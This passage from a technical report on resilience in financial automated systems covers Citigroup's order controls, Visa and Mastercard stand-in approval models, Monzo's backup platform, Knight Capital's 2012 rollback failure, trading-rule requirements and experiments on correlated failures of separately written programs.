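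A limit of $4 billion would still allow an order of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader intended. The desk could therefore combine the controls, with a warning above $100 million, a second approval above $500 million and a hard block above $4 billion. Few legitimate orders would need a colleague's approval, so the colleague would have time to check each one properly.

The approver also needs different information from the trader, because somebody who checked the same field on 2 May would have seen the same −58,000,000. After a $2.7 million loss in 2018, Citigroup told the PRA that traders would need a desk head's consent for orders without a price limit. The 2022 mistake was in the order's size, which that rule did not address.

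Hard limits also weaken if staff can change them freely or forget to restore them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the business changed a limit on order size about 985 times without approval, which they did not know they needed. In March 2020 Citigroup relaxed another control, which suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. It raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, then did not review it for two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion.

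A control can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, a software change at Citigroup accidentally switched off a check for duplicate orders. Four months later, one client's order generated more than a million orders to an exchange, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the check that should have triggered it was off. A planted test, like the fictitious customer for sanctions screening, could have exposed the fault in January.

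A bank faces the same choices with a machine-learning model. A model alert is like a soft block, because the model keeps running until somebody acts, while a guardrail is like a hard block. A bank could let a fraud model continue after a small rise in refused payments, require a manager's decision after a larger one, and switch to the back-up automatically if the model refused a fifth of all payments.

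### A usable model alert

Once the team has grouped related signals, the broken country feed in the card example produces a single message. That message should start with the consequence, which is that refusals have tripled since 14:00, adding about ten a minute. It can then give the evidence, which is that a third of the country fields are blank. At Citigroup, each of the 284 alerts showed the size of one order, so someone had to add them up to see what was happening.

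The message should also go to a named person who can order the switch-over. If it goes to a shared team address, each member may assume that someone else is dealing with it. The named person has to change with the rota, and anyone covering for an absent colleague must understand the alerts and have the same authority. If the recipient doesn't acknowledge the message within, say, five minutes, the system should telephone a second person.

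A bank has to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds to an alert. At Citigroup, automatic suspensions blocked $163 billion of orders and would have held them until staff released them. The 284 information alerts did not suspend orders, so the algorithm kept trading when nobody responded.

The right default depends on how often the alerts are real. Let *q* be the share that are, and let *f* and *b* again be the extra wrong refusals a minute from the faulty model and the back-up. Switching over saves *f* − *b* wrong refusals a minute if the alert is real and adds *b* if it is false. On average it helps if

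*q* × (*f* − *b*) > (1 − *q*) × *b*, which simplifies to *q* > *b*/*f*.

With *f* at 10 and *b* at 3, automatic switch-over is worthwhile if more than 30% of the alerts are real. Only 0.6% of alerts from the monitor described earlier were real, so automatic switch-over would do far more harm than good there. The bank could switch automatically only on strong combinations of evidence, such as a tripled refusal rate together with blank fields, and send weaker alerts to the second person by default. If nobody answered a strong alert for four hours at night, the automatic switch would prevent 1,680 wrong refusals.

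A bank can test these arrangements by sending an unannounced practice alert and measuring the time until someone with authority makes a decision. It should do this when the usual team is away, for example on a public holiday just after a handover.

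## Visa's back-up model for card approvals

The networks that carry card payments have long provided a back-up for banks' approval systems. In 2020, Visa added a machine-learning model to its back-up. When the back-up is in use, the model replaces the card issuer's whole approval system, which can include ordinary software as well as machine learning.

### How a network stands in for a bank

A shop's bank sends each payment request to the card network, which forwards it to the bank that issued the card. The issuer checks the card, the account's status, the available money or credit and its fraud controls, then answers within seconds, as *SoK* (2026) describes. If the issuer doesn't answer, the network approves or declines the payment on its behalf, which is called stand-in processing. According to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, stand-in processing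 is as old as Visa's processing system and covers every issuer that uses that system.

Some outages are planned. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) let an American member take its cash-machine processing down for up to ten hours of scheduled maintenance a month, plus four hours of emergency work. Visa counts 101 million outage transactions a year.

Traditionally, the network applies fixed rules the issuer chose in advance. In PYMNTS's *How AI Helps Visa ‘Step In’ (Smartly) When Issuers Go Offline*, a Visa executive gave the example of a $500 limit for all cards in a portfolio. Under that rule alone, the network would approve a $450 purchase on a card previously used only for $3 coffees and refuse a $600 hotel bill for a customer who pays one every week.

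Issuers tend to set these rules cautiously. Visa's *Smarter STIP*, an undated technical account of the newer system, reports a 67% approval rate under the old rules, compared with an average of 93% when issuers make the decisions themselves. In February 2019, a large Canadian processor was down for eight hours, and stand-in processing declined all 600,000 payments. In January 2019, during a three-hour outage at a Latin American bank, stand-in processing approved 49% of payments and declined 200,000.

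Issuers have reason to be cautious when they cannot check balances, because they may pay out money their customers do not have. During an outage in August 2023, some Bank of Ireland customers withdrew more than they had in their accounts, up to €500 with a card (Grantham-Philips, 2023). Stand-in rules may have played no part in this, but a bank that approves payments without checking balances runs the same risk.

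### A model that imitates the issuer

Visa (2020) announced Smarter Stand-In Processing in August 2020 and launched it that October. The model predicts whether the issuer would have approved a payment. It is not a fraud model, because most declines have causes other than fraud, such as a low balance or a limit on card activity.

Visa trained the model on billions of ordinary payments from a six-month period, with the issuers' real decisions as the answers to learn. It could not use stand-in payments because there were too few of them and nobody knew what the absent issuer would have decided. The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a numerical summary of what came before. It can therefore consider a cardholder's history, whereas the old rules treated every card in a group alike. Visa found it 10% better than conventional machine-learning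 methods such as combinations of decision trees.

Training takes more than a week, so Visa has to have the model ready before an outage begins.

### What the 95% match rate means

Visa says that the model makes the same decision as the issuer 95% of the time. The figure comes from Visa's own offline simulation, which used payments from the last quarter of 2019 for issuers worldwide. Because the simulation compared the model's decisions with the issuers' own, the issuers must have been working at the time. It therefore provides little evidence of how customers behave in a real outage, when they may retry declined payments or rush to withdraw cash.

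The 95% match rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because if issuers approve 93% of payments, a rule that approves everything matches them 93% of the time. The model can improve on that rule only by declining payments that issuers also decline. Of one million payments, an issuer with the average approval rate would decline 70,000, and a model with a 95% match rate would differ from the issuer on 50,000. In a six-month test of the American model, its approval rate stayed within about one percentage point of the issuers' on average. These figures imply that the model approves between 20,000 and 30,000 payments that the issuer would have declined, and so reproduces 57% to 71% of the declines. The estimate is rough because it combines worldwide and American results.

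The old rules were much worse. If they approved 67% of the same payments, they must have disagreed with the issuer on between 26% and 40% of them. *Credit Where It's Due*, an article that relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes the old system as half as accurate as the new one. The old system would then have matched the issuer's decisions about 48% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with Visa's approval rates.

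A different decision is not necessarily a mistake. Some of the 50,000 will be better than the issuer's own, for example when the issuer would have refused an honest customer. The 950,000 matching decisions, meanwhile, include the issuer's errors that the model has copied. Let the issuer make *e* errors, let the back-up decide *m* payments differently, and let *k* of those differences correct an issuer's error. The back-up copies *e* − *k* errors and adds *m* − *k* of its own, which makes

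*e* + *m* − 2*k*

in total. If the issuer makes 20,000 errors in a million payments (an invented figure), the back-up makes between 30,000 and 70,000. The match rate alone cannot narrow that range.

The back-up model is more likely to copy an issuer's errors the longer they have lasted. If an issuer has wrongly refused customers in one town for a year, the model learns to refuse them too. But if the issuer's country feed broke five minutes ago, as in the £240 example, the training data predate the fault and the model would probably approve the payment. The model is useful after a sudden failure because it reflects the issuer's earlier decisions. Visa also says that the service keeps learning as issuers' behaviour changes. Faster learning would lead it to copy a new fault sooner.

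A model that imitates an issuer's decisions also lacks some of the issuer's information. If a customer pays her rent by bank transfer, the payment does not pass through the card network, so the network has no record that she has only £40 left. It can only estimate from her card payments whether the issuer would approve a £100 payment.

### Later results and Mastercard's system

Visa has published one result from a real outage, at the Swiss bank UBS. Approval rates rose by more than 30% for online and other remote payments and by 20% for in-person payments, bringing them much closer to the bank's normal rate. Higher approval rates are good for customers, but they don't show whether the extra approvals were sound, since approving every payment would have raised the rates further. To judge those approvals, UBS would need to know how many ended in fraud or unpaid debt.

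Visa also claims that the system could cut declines by up to 50%, based on an analysis of one American issuer in early 2020. Visa (2021) named new clients in Brazil and Qatar but gave no new match rate. In August 2026 Visa still cited the late-2019 simulation on its product page. The main evidence for the model's accuracy therefore predates the pandemic, which changed how people spend and could have changed how issuers decide which transactions to approve.

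Mastercard (2023) announced a comparable AI feature, Dynamic Decisioning, that makes stand-in decisions for issuers. According to Mastercard's *Payment Resiliency*, the feature uses more than 200 variables to mirror an issuer's patterns and raises approval rates by 20%. Like the UBS result, that figure doesn't show whether the system approved the right payments. A separate option lets issuers share their cardholders' spending limits with the network. This addresses the problem of the customer with £40 left, provided the issuer keeps the limits up to date.

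### Forms of back-up

A bank that wants its own back-up has four main choices. The table compares them for a model that approves payments.

| Back-up | Cost | Speed of each decision | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Low | Milliseconds | Review the limits as prices and habits change |
| Previous model | Low, because it already exists | About the same as the main model | Keep its data feeds and software working |
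| Independently built model | High | About the same as the main model | Separate data, tests and retraining |
| Manual handling | Low when idle, high in use | Minutes or hours | Keep enough trained staff |

Simple rules are the easiest to understand and repair, but crude ones can lead a bank to turn away many good customers, as the 67% approval rate shows. The previous model treats customers more individually, but it grows less accurate as their habits change and may need an input that the bank has since stopped collecting. Returning to old software can also spread a fault, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

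Manual review cannot keep up with payment volume. If reviewing a payment takes three minutes, a bank that receives 1,000 payments a minute needs 3,000 reviewers working at once. Even if rules settle 98% of payments, the rest would need 60 reviewers. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman doubt that banks still have the staff and skills for the manual procedures in their continuity plans, since many have cut those procedures back as AI took over the work.

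The British digital bank Monzo has gone furthest towards an independent back-up, although its back-up is ordinary software. Monzo Stand-in approves payments with separately written programs and runs on Google's cloud, while the main bank runs on Amazon's. Monzo considers a mistake in its own code at least as likely to cause an outage as a failure of the cloud provider, and a second copy of the same code would repeat the mistake.

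*How Monzo tolerates full cloud outages* (Lawson and Chatfield, 2025) reports that Monzo's back-up has 18 services, compared with more than 3,000 on the main platform, and costs about 1% as much to run. Fewer than 1% of the bank's software changes have to go into it. However, customers lose some functions during an outage, and the back-up declines all gambling payments. The running-cost figure also excludes salaries, and Monzo needed a team of six engineers to build the system, according to LeadDev's *How Monzo built a ‘Stand-in’ platform to sidestep costly outages* (2025). A smaller bank might need nearly as many people for far fewer customers.

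### How ready the back-up should be

The same back-up can be idle, loaded or running in parallel. An idle back-up is a stored program that staff have to start. A loaded one is running with current data but makes no decisions. One running in parallel makes a decision on every live payment, but the bank discards those decisions unless it switches to the back-up.

| Readiness | Running cost | Time to switch over | Upkeep |
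|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Little more than storage | Minutes to days | Start it regularly to check that it still works |
| Loaded | Some computers and live data feeds | Seconds to minutes | Check that its data are current |
| Running in parallel | Up to that of a second main model | Seconds | Investigate differences between the two |

In the £240 example, each minute on the faulty model instead of the back-up adds seven wrong refusals. An idle back-up that takes two hours to start therefore leads to 840 more wrong refusals than one that takes over immediately. A two-hour delay would hardly matter for a credit model that decides mortgage applications within a week.

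A loaded back-up can also fall behind. Monzo copies balances to its back-up continuously and alerts staff if the copies lag too far. Suppose a customer has £150 and spends £100 just before the main platform fails. If that payment has not reached the back-up, she can spend another £100 and end up £50 overdrawn. Monzo will honour the second payment, because the main platform later accepts every decision the back-up has made. Monzo considers such overdrafts extremely unlikely.

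Monzo keeps its back-up loaded, runs a share of live payments through it in parallel, and always has a few real customers using it. The parallel run tests only the back-up's decisions. With real customers, Monzo can also check whether the answer reaches Mastercard and the payment appears in the right account.

In August 2024 most of Monzo's systems failed for about an hour, and the bank switched all its customers to the back-up for the first time. The back-up also kept basic functions going during a later two-hour outage, but one customer reported a failed subscription payment and another could not reach support by phone, according to American Banker's *Two-hour outage hits Monzo banking services*.

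### Outages and bad decisions

The network can easily detect an outage by timing how long it waits for an answer. Fiserv's *Stand-in Details*, a technical guide from a payments company, lists the response codes for Visa. Code 1 means that Visa stood in because the request timed out, code 4 means that the issuer was unavailable, and code 5 means that the issuer answered. Since each payment has its own code, the network can stand in for some payments while the issuer still answers others.

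In the £240 example, the bank's faulty model responds on time, so the payment is refused with code 5. The payment never reaches Visa's back-up, however accurate that model is. The message doesn't show whether the refusal was a mistake.

Galletti and Goldman describe banks where compliance staff restrict AI systems because they doubt the output, even though the systems are still available. Someone has to doubt the output before a system is restricted, and for a payment model that requires a model alert.

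Monzo's engineers switch over by hand, although the bank says a program could apply the same criteria. Mastercard lets issuers prepare sets of stand-in rules that take effect automatically under conditions the issuers define in advance. Automatic switching suits outages, because a false alarm is unlikely when hundreds of requests in a row have timed out. It helps with doubtful decisions only if enough of the alerts are real.

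### Using disagreement as an alert

A back-up that runs in parallel can help detect bad decisions as well as replace them. Each time the two models decide on the same payment, a program records whether they agree. Monzo does this for some of its payments. It expects some differences, sets a tolerable range for them and investigates any increase.

Suppose the invented bank's two models normally disagree on eight of its 1,000 payments a minute, or 80 in ten minutes, give or take 9. When the country feed breaks, the main model refuses another ten payments a minute. If the back-up does not use the shop's country and approves them, disagreements rise to 180 in ten minutes. The bank could save computing power by running the back-up on only a tenth of payments. It would then see 18 disagreements in ten minutes instead of 8, give or take 3, which is still a visible change.

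The ordinary refusal rate shows this fault as clearly as disagreement between the models does. Disagreement is more useful when the total number of refusals stays the same. Suppose the main model starts to refuse three more honest customers a minute in one region and approves three more payments a minute in another. The refusal rate does not change, but if the back-up still decides as the main model used to, there are six more disagreements a minute, which raises the ten-minute count from 80 to 140. Disagreement should also cause fewer false alarms than the refusal rate on the first day of the Christmas sales, if unusual spending affects both models in a similar way.

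The number of disagreements does not show which model is wrong. Staff can review a sample of the payments on which the models disagreed, or first check which model has changed its behaviour. A new version of the main model will disagree with the back-up more often, perhaps because it is better, so the bank has to set a new normal range after each release.

Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that they are working than disagreement is that something is wrong. If both use the same broken data feed, they may make the same mistakes and agree as often as before. If the back-up is trained to imitate the main model, the alert also stops once the bank retrains it on the main model's faulty decisions, because the two agree again even though nobody has fixed the fault.

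### Avoiding repeated switching

A badly designed automatic switch can move payments back and forth between the main model and the back-up. Suppose a program switches to the back-up when refusals exceed 1% and returns when they fall below 1%. After the country feed breaks, refusals reach 1.5% and the program switches over. The back-up refuses only 0.8% of payments, so the program returns to the main model even though the feed is still broken. Refusals rise again, and the cycle repeats until somebody intervenes.

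The program mistakenly uses measurements of the back-up to assess the main model. The bank should keep the main model running in parallel during the repair and assess it by the decisions it would have made. The bank can also set different thresholds for switching to the back-up and returning to the main model. For example, it could switch above 1.2% but return only after the main model has stayed below 0.7% for half an hour.

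Customers can return to the main model gradually, for example 5% first, then 25%, then all of them, with a pause at each step to check the results. Monzo's engineers manually decide when to switch back, and they move the app's users gradually so that the recovering platform does not receive all its traffic at once.

Repeated switching also splits individual payments between the two systems. A card terminal may lose its connection after the back-up has approved a payment, and the request to cancel that payment may arrive after the main system has resumed processing payments. Monzo had to design its records to give the right balance regardless of which system handled each step or the order in which messages arrive. A bank whose records cannot do this should switch as rarely as possible.

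### When a back-up pays for itself

In an invented example, a back-up model costs £400,000 a year. While the main model is failing, the bank loses £60,000 an hour without the back-up and £20,000 an hour with it. The back-up therefore saves £40,000 an hour and breaks even at ten hours of failure a year.

This assumes that the bank notices every failure at once. If alerts catch failures for only half of the time they last, the back-up works for only half of those hours, and the bank needs 20 hours of failure a year to break even. More generally, let *C* be the yearly cost, *L* and *B* the hourly losses without and with the back-up, and *c* the share of failure time during which it is in use. The break-even number of hours is

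*C* / (*c* × (*L* − *B*)).

| Hours of failure a year | Net gain if the back-up covers all of them | Net gain if it covers half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −£200,000 | −£300,000 |
| 10 | £0 | −£200,000 |
| 20 | £400,000 | £0 |
| 45 | £1,400,000 | £500,000 |

At 20 hours of failure a year, covering three quarters of that time instead of half is worth £200,000. If better alerts cost less than that, the bank should buy them before it improves the back-up.

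False alarms reduce the gain, because the back-up makes more errors than the main model. Each hour on the back-up while the main model is working properly costs £20,000. Ten such hours a year cost £200,000 and raise the break-even point from 10 hours of failure to 15, even if the alerts catch every real failure immediately.

The cheapest adequate back-up may be the better investment. Suppose simple rules cost £50,000 a year and reduce the loss to £35,000 an hour, compared with £20,000 for the £400,000 back-up. The rules save £25,000 an hour, so they break even after two hours of use a year. The £400,000 back-up saves more overall only if the bank uses it for more than about 23 hours a year.

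Outages can last long enough for these sums to matter. Nine large British banks and building societies had at least 803 hours of technology outages in two years, or about 45 hours a year each on average, according to Treasury Committee figures in Finextra's *Monzo develops backup bank to cover outages*. In one three-day outage at Barclays, 56% of online payments failed, and the bank expected to pay customers £5 million to £7.5 million in compensation. That is roughly £70,000 to £104,000 an hour over 72 hours, not counting any other losses.

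These figures cover failures of whole banking systems. A second fraud model would not have repaired Barclays' mainframe, for example. A bank considering a back-up for one model should count only the hours when that model failed and its replacement could have worked. Without good monitoring, it will probably count too few hours, because it has no record of failures nobody noticed.

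## Knight Capital's failed rollback in 2012

Rolling back a bad release can make a failure worse, even if the earlier version of the program used to work. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. The fault was in ordinary software for routing share orders, not machine learning. But banks can also roll back models, and the conditions that made Knight's rollback harmful can arise with them too.

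The main account of the incident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### Seven servers out of eight

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in listed American shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS ran on eight servers.

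The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August. Knight wrote new code to handle these orders and to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Knight reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, to start the new code. The flag therefore still started Power Peg on any server that had the old code.

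Power Peg was also defective by then. It originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders regardless of how many shares had already traded.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. No written procedure required a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. The staged installation, normally a precaution, cannot have revealed much because the exchange's programme had not started and there were no live orders of the new kind.

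The first signs came at 8:01 on 1 August, when Knight received orders for pre-market trading. By the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so nobody had a warning to dismiss, unlike the Citigroup trader.

After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth kept trading on orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Knight's share price fell by three quarters in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight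 Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Getco, a rival, helped to rescue Knight and later merged with it.

### How the rollback spread the fault

Knight's technology staff searched for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders continued to arrive with the flag set, and these servers now ran Power Peg as well. The table compares what the staff did with other steps they could have taken.

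| Action | Seven updated servers | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fill each order and stop | Keeps trading |
| Remove the new code (what staff did) | Keep trading | Keeps trading |
| Remove the new code and block flagged orders | Handle other orders as in July | Handles other orders as in July |
| Add the new code to the eighth server | Fill each order and stop | Fills each order and stops |
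| Disconnect SMARS from the exchanges | Send nothing | Sends nothing |

The SEC does not report what the staff believed, but they probably blamed the new code because the trouble started on the first morning it was used. Removing a faulty release usually ends the fault, but here the only faulty server was the one that had not received the release. The staff also restored July's code without stopping the flagged orders, which started Power Peg and had not been present in July.

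The SEC does not give the time of the rollback or the number of orders that arrived after it, so it is unclear how much of the loss the rollback caused. If new orders were spread evenly over the servers, the rollback raised the share that started Power Peg from one in eight to all of them.

That eightfold increase shows how confident a team should be before it tries such a remedy. Let *p* be the probability that the new code is at fault, and suppose the rollback ends the losses if it is and multiplies them by eight if it is not. The expected rate of loss, as a multiple of the current one, is

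8 × (1 − *p*).

This is below 1 only if *p* exceeds 87.5%. A team that was 80% sure would on average increase its losses by 60%. Knight's staff could not have known the multiple, but they could have removed the code from one server first. Again assuming evenly spread orders, that would have doubled the rate at which new orders started Power Peg, and staff would have known from the increase to leave the other six servers alone.

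### What a kill switch would have done

Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the unwanted trading whatever its cause. If Knight had done so after five minutes, it would have built up about $740 million of unwanted positions at the average rate, compared with $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. A loss in proportion to those positions would have been about $51 million. A kill switch doesn't reverse trades, so Knight would still have had to unwind the positions.

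Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router behaved abnormally, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account when the market opened. But that account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

Without a diagnosis, Knight would therefore have had to stop more than SMARS. The router handled about 1% of trading in listed American shares, compared with 10% for the whole firm. The less staff know about a fault, the more they have to stop, and the more reluctant they will be to do it. Even an alert that only names the faulty system, as the 97 emails did, can allow a much narrower stop.

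The account had a $2 million limit on its total positions, but Knight had not linked that limit to a control that could block orders. Positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted almost immediately, faster than any person. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. For its overall positions, it relied on a screen that did not display the limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

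### Rolling back a model

A rollback can fail in similar ways at the invented bank with the £240 card payment. Suppose the bank releases a new version of its fraud model on Monday and also changes the shop's country code from letters to numbers. On Tuesday refusals rise for an unrelated reason, and the team restores last week's version. That version was built to read "GB", so it treats "826" as blank. A blank raises the fraud score, so the bank now refuses even more honest customers.

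A threshold left unchanged after a rollback is harder to notice. Suppose the old model gave lower scores, and the bank asked customers to confirm payments that scored at least 0.5, compared with 0.7 under the new model. If the team restores the old model but leaves the threshold at 0.7, confirmations and refusals both fall, and the rollback appears to have worked. But if two payments a minute are fraudulent and 20% of these score between 0.5 and 0.7, another 24 fraudulent payments an hour go through unchecked. The bank would learn of this from chargebacks weeks later.

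A rollback can also restore a defect the new version was meant to fix. If the bank replaced the old model because it missed thieves testing cards with £2 payments, the old model can miss them again. This may be acceptable for an hour, particularly if the team adds a temporary rule requiring confirmation for very small payments at unfamiliar shops. The team can only add that rule if somebody has recorded why the bank replaced the old model.

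The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates supervision of EU financial markets, recommends that firms consider retesting their trading programs after they retrain a machine-learning component, replace a data feed, or change thresholds, alert triggers or the logic of a kill switch. The recommendation appears in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A rollback can reverse several such changes at once, so firms have the same reason to consider retesting after one. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change. A model from three months ago may therefore differ from today's by much more than the changes in the latest release.

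### Preparing a safe return

A bank can avoid many of these faults by storing each version as a package that contains the model, the code that prepares its inputs, the thresholds and other settings, and a copy or exact record of the training data. The team then restores the whole package and cannot forget the threshold. But the package doesn't contain the live feeds, which may have changed since it was stored. To detect problems from such changes, the bank can run the previous package each night on a sample of yesterday's payments and check for blank fields and unusual scores.

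A program should also compare what is installed on each server. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found Knight's missed server and prevented the event. Comparing results by server also helps. If one of eight servers refuses 5% of payments and the others refuse 0.5%, the overall rate is about 1.1%, which could look like a mild problem across all servers. With separate rates, an engineer would quickly see which server is faulty.

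A gradual release limits the harm only if the new version handles real cases at each stage. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that ten trading firms released their programs slowly and in phases. Good practice included small pilot trades, which the firms examined closely. A bank that handles 1,000 payments a minute could similarly give a new fraud model 1% of them, or 600 an hour. In an hour, a sound model would refuse about three of these payments, and one with a tripled refusal rate about nine. If the bank halts the release at seven refusals, it would stop the faulty model about 79% of the time and the sound one about 3% of the time. The fault would cause about six wrong refusals in that hour, compared with 600 in a full release.

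Staff also need to rehearse the switch, whether they return to an earlier version or move to a separate back-up. A rehearsal shows how long the switch takes, whether the replacement can read current data and whether someone with authority is available. If the invented bank moves 5% of its payments to the back-up for an hour, it wrongly refuses about nine more customers. Monzo in effect rehearses continuously, because it always keeps a few real customers on its back-up.

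Rehearsals carry their own risk, as Knight had found in October 2011. It used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and one desk was still using the data to generate price quotes when trading began on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. A rehearsal therefore has to include the return to normal operation, with a check that the live system is using live data. Knight added such a check to its disaster recovery checklist and changed the system involved, but it did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

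The bank should decide in advance how long staff can look for the cause of a fault before they must act. It could require a switch to the back-up model if refusals have doubled and nobody has found the cause within ten minutes. The team can then keep investigating without the delay harming customers.

### What the trading rules require

In 2012, American brokers with direct access to exchanges already had to control such risks under Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, with a fine of $12 million (SEC, 2013). The rule requires controls that reject erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, but it does not mention a kill switch (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011).

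The EU does require one, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. The table compares the two sets of rules with Knight's controls.

| Control | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 | Knight in August 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on total exposure | Reject orders above preset limits | Block orders that endanger the firm's risk limits | Limits that did not block orders |
| Repeated orders | Reject apparent duplicates | Disable the system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person restarts it | No comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS |
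| Alerts | Immediate reports of trades to surveillance staff | Alerts within five seconds | No automatic alerts on total exposure |
| Emergency stop | Not mentioned | Ability to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | No procedure for halting SMARS |
| Yearly check | Review, with certification by the chief executive | Review and test of continuity plans | Review that did not consider a failure of SMARS |

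The kill function in RTS 6 cancels only orders that have not yet traded, so it is narrower than a full kill switch. It would have achieved little by itself at Knight, because SMARS would have kept sending new orders. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the trading program without causing disorder in the market.

The five-second limit covers the alert but not the time staff take to respond. At its average rate, Knight made about 7,400 trades and added $12 million of positions in five seconds. If staff had taken five minutes to act after the alert, the positions would have grown by another $740 million. The rule that disables a system after repeated executions could have mattered more than a fast alert, because it does not depend on anyone's response.

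Rules also work only if firms look for what might fail. Before 2012, Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls satisfied Rule 15c3-5, but their assessment largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Staff disagreed over whether some of the later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to identify them. Surveys that count banks' safeguards without evaluating them have a similar weakness. In 2025 the FCA still found trading firms with outdated policies, unclear procedures for testing and release, or no clearly defined owner for some controls.

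### Stopping in trading and in payments

A firm that trades with its own money can usually stop at little cost, because it gives up some profit but leaves no customer waiting. The main danger is a half-finished trade, for example if the firm has bought shares but not yet sold the futures that would offset the risk. RTS 6 requires a plan for managing the orders and positions that remain after a stop. Stopping would have cost Knight more, because it also served customers, who would have had to send their orders elsewhere, but continuing to trade lost it an average of about $10 million a minute.

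Stopping payments can do much more harm than the fault. The table uses the broken country feed again, with 1,000 payments a minute.

| Response | Extra wrong refusals a minute | Effect on fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the faulty model running | 10 | Most checks continue |
| Stop the model and refuse everything | Nearly 1,000 | No fraudulent payment goes through |
| Stop the model and approve everything | None | Every fraudulent payment goes through |
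| Roll back to last month's version | About 10, because it reads the same feed | Most checks continue |
| Switch to the back-up | 3 | Cruder checks continue |

Refusing every payment harms honest customers about 100 times as much as the fault does. If two payments a minute are fraudulent, at £200 each, approving every payment lets through £24,000 of fraud an hour, and far more once thieves notice. A kill switch alone makes sense here only in extreme cases, such as a model that refuses almost every customer.

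The only other option for a card issuer without its own back-up is to disconnect its approval system and let the card network answer. Based on Visa's published figures, its stand-in model would refuse 20 to 30 of every 1,000 payments that the issuer would have approved. The broken feed causes only ten wrong refusals, so the bank should leave the faulty model running while engineers repair the feed. If the fault were causing 200 wrong refusals a minute, the bank should disconnect at once.

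## Experiments on whether two models fail together

A back-up model is no use if it fails whenever the main model fails, however good its average record. A single bank is unlikely to see enough failures to learn how often the two fail together, so the best evidence comes from experiments. The best-known experiments used ordinary programs instead of machine-learning models, but the main explanation for their results, that some cases are hard for everyone, applies to models as well.

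### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and using the majority's answer. They called this N-version programming. If each of two programs fails on one case in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one case in a million.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all used the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests,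 so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases. They compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those.

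To see whether chance could explain this, let *p*ᵢ be the share of cases on which program *i* failed. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given case is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × Σ *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The probability that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, where *P*₀ is the probability that none fail and *P*₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software research, calculates that independent failures would produce about 127 joint failures in a million cases. The standard deviation is about 11, so the observed 1,255 is roughly 100 standard deviations above that prediction.

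Individual pairs varied widely around the average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases. Program 20, from California, failed on only 936 of the million cases, but these included all 323, so it would have been useless as a back-up for program 8. As a back-up for program 6, which failed 1,149 times, it would have covered all but three failures. Nobody could have predicted this difference from program 20's failure rate alone.

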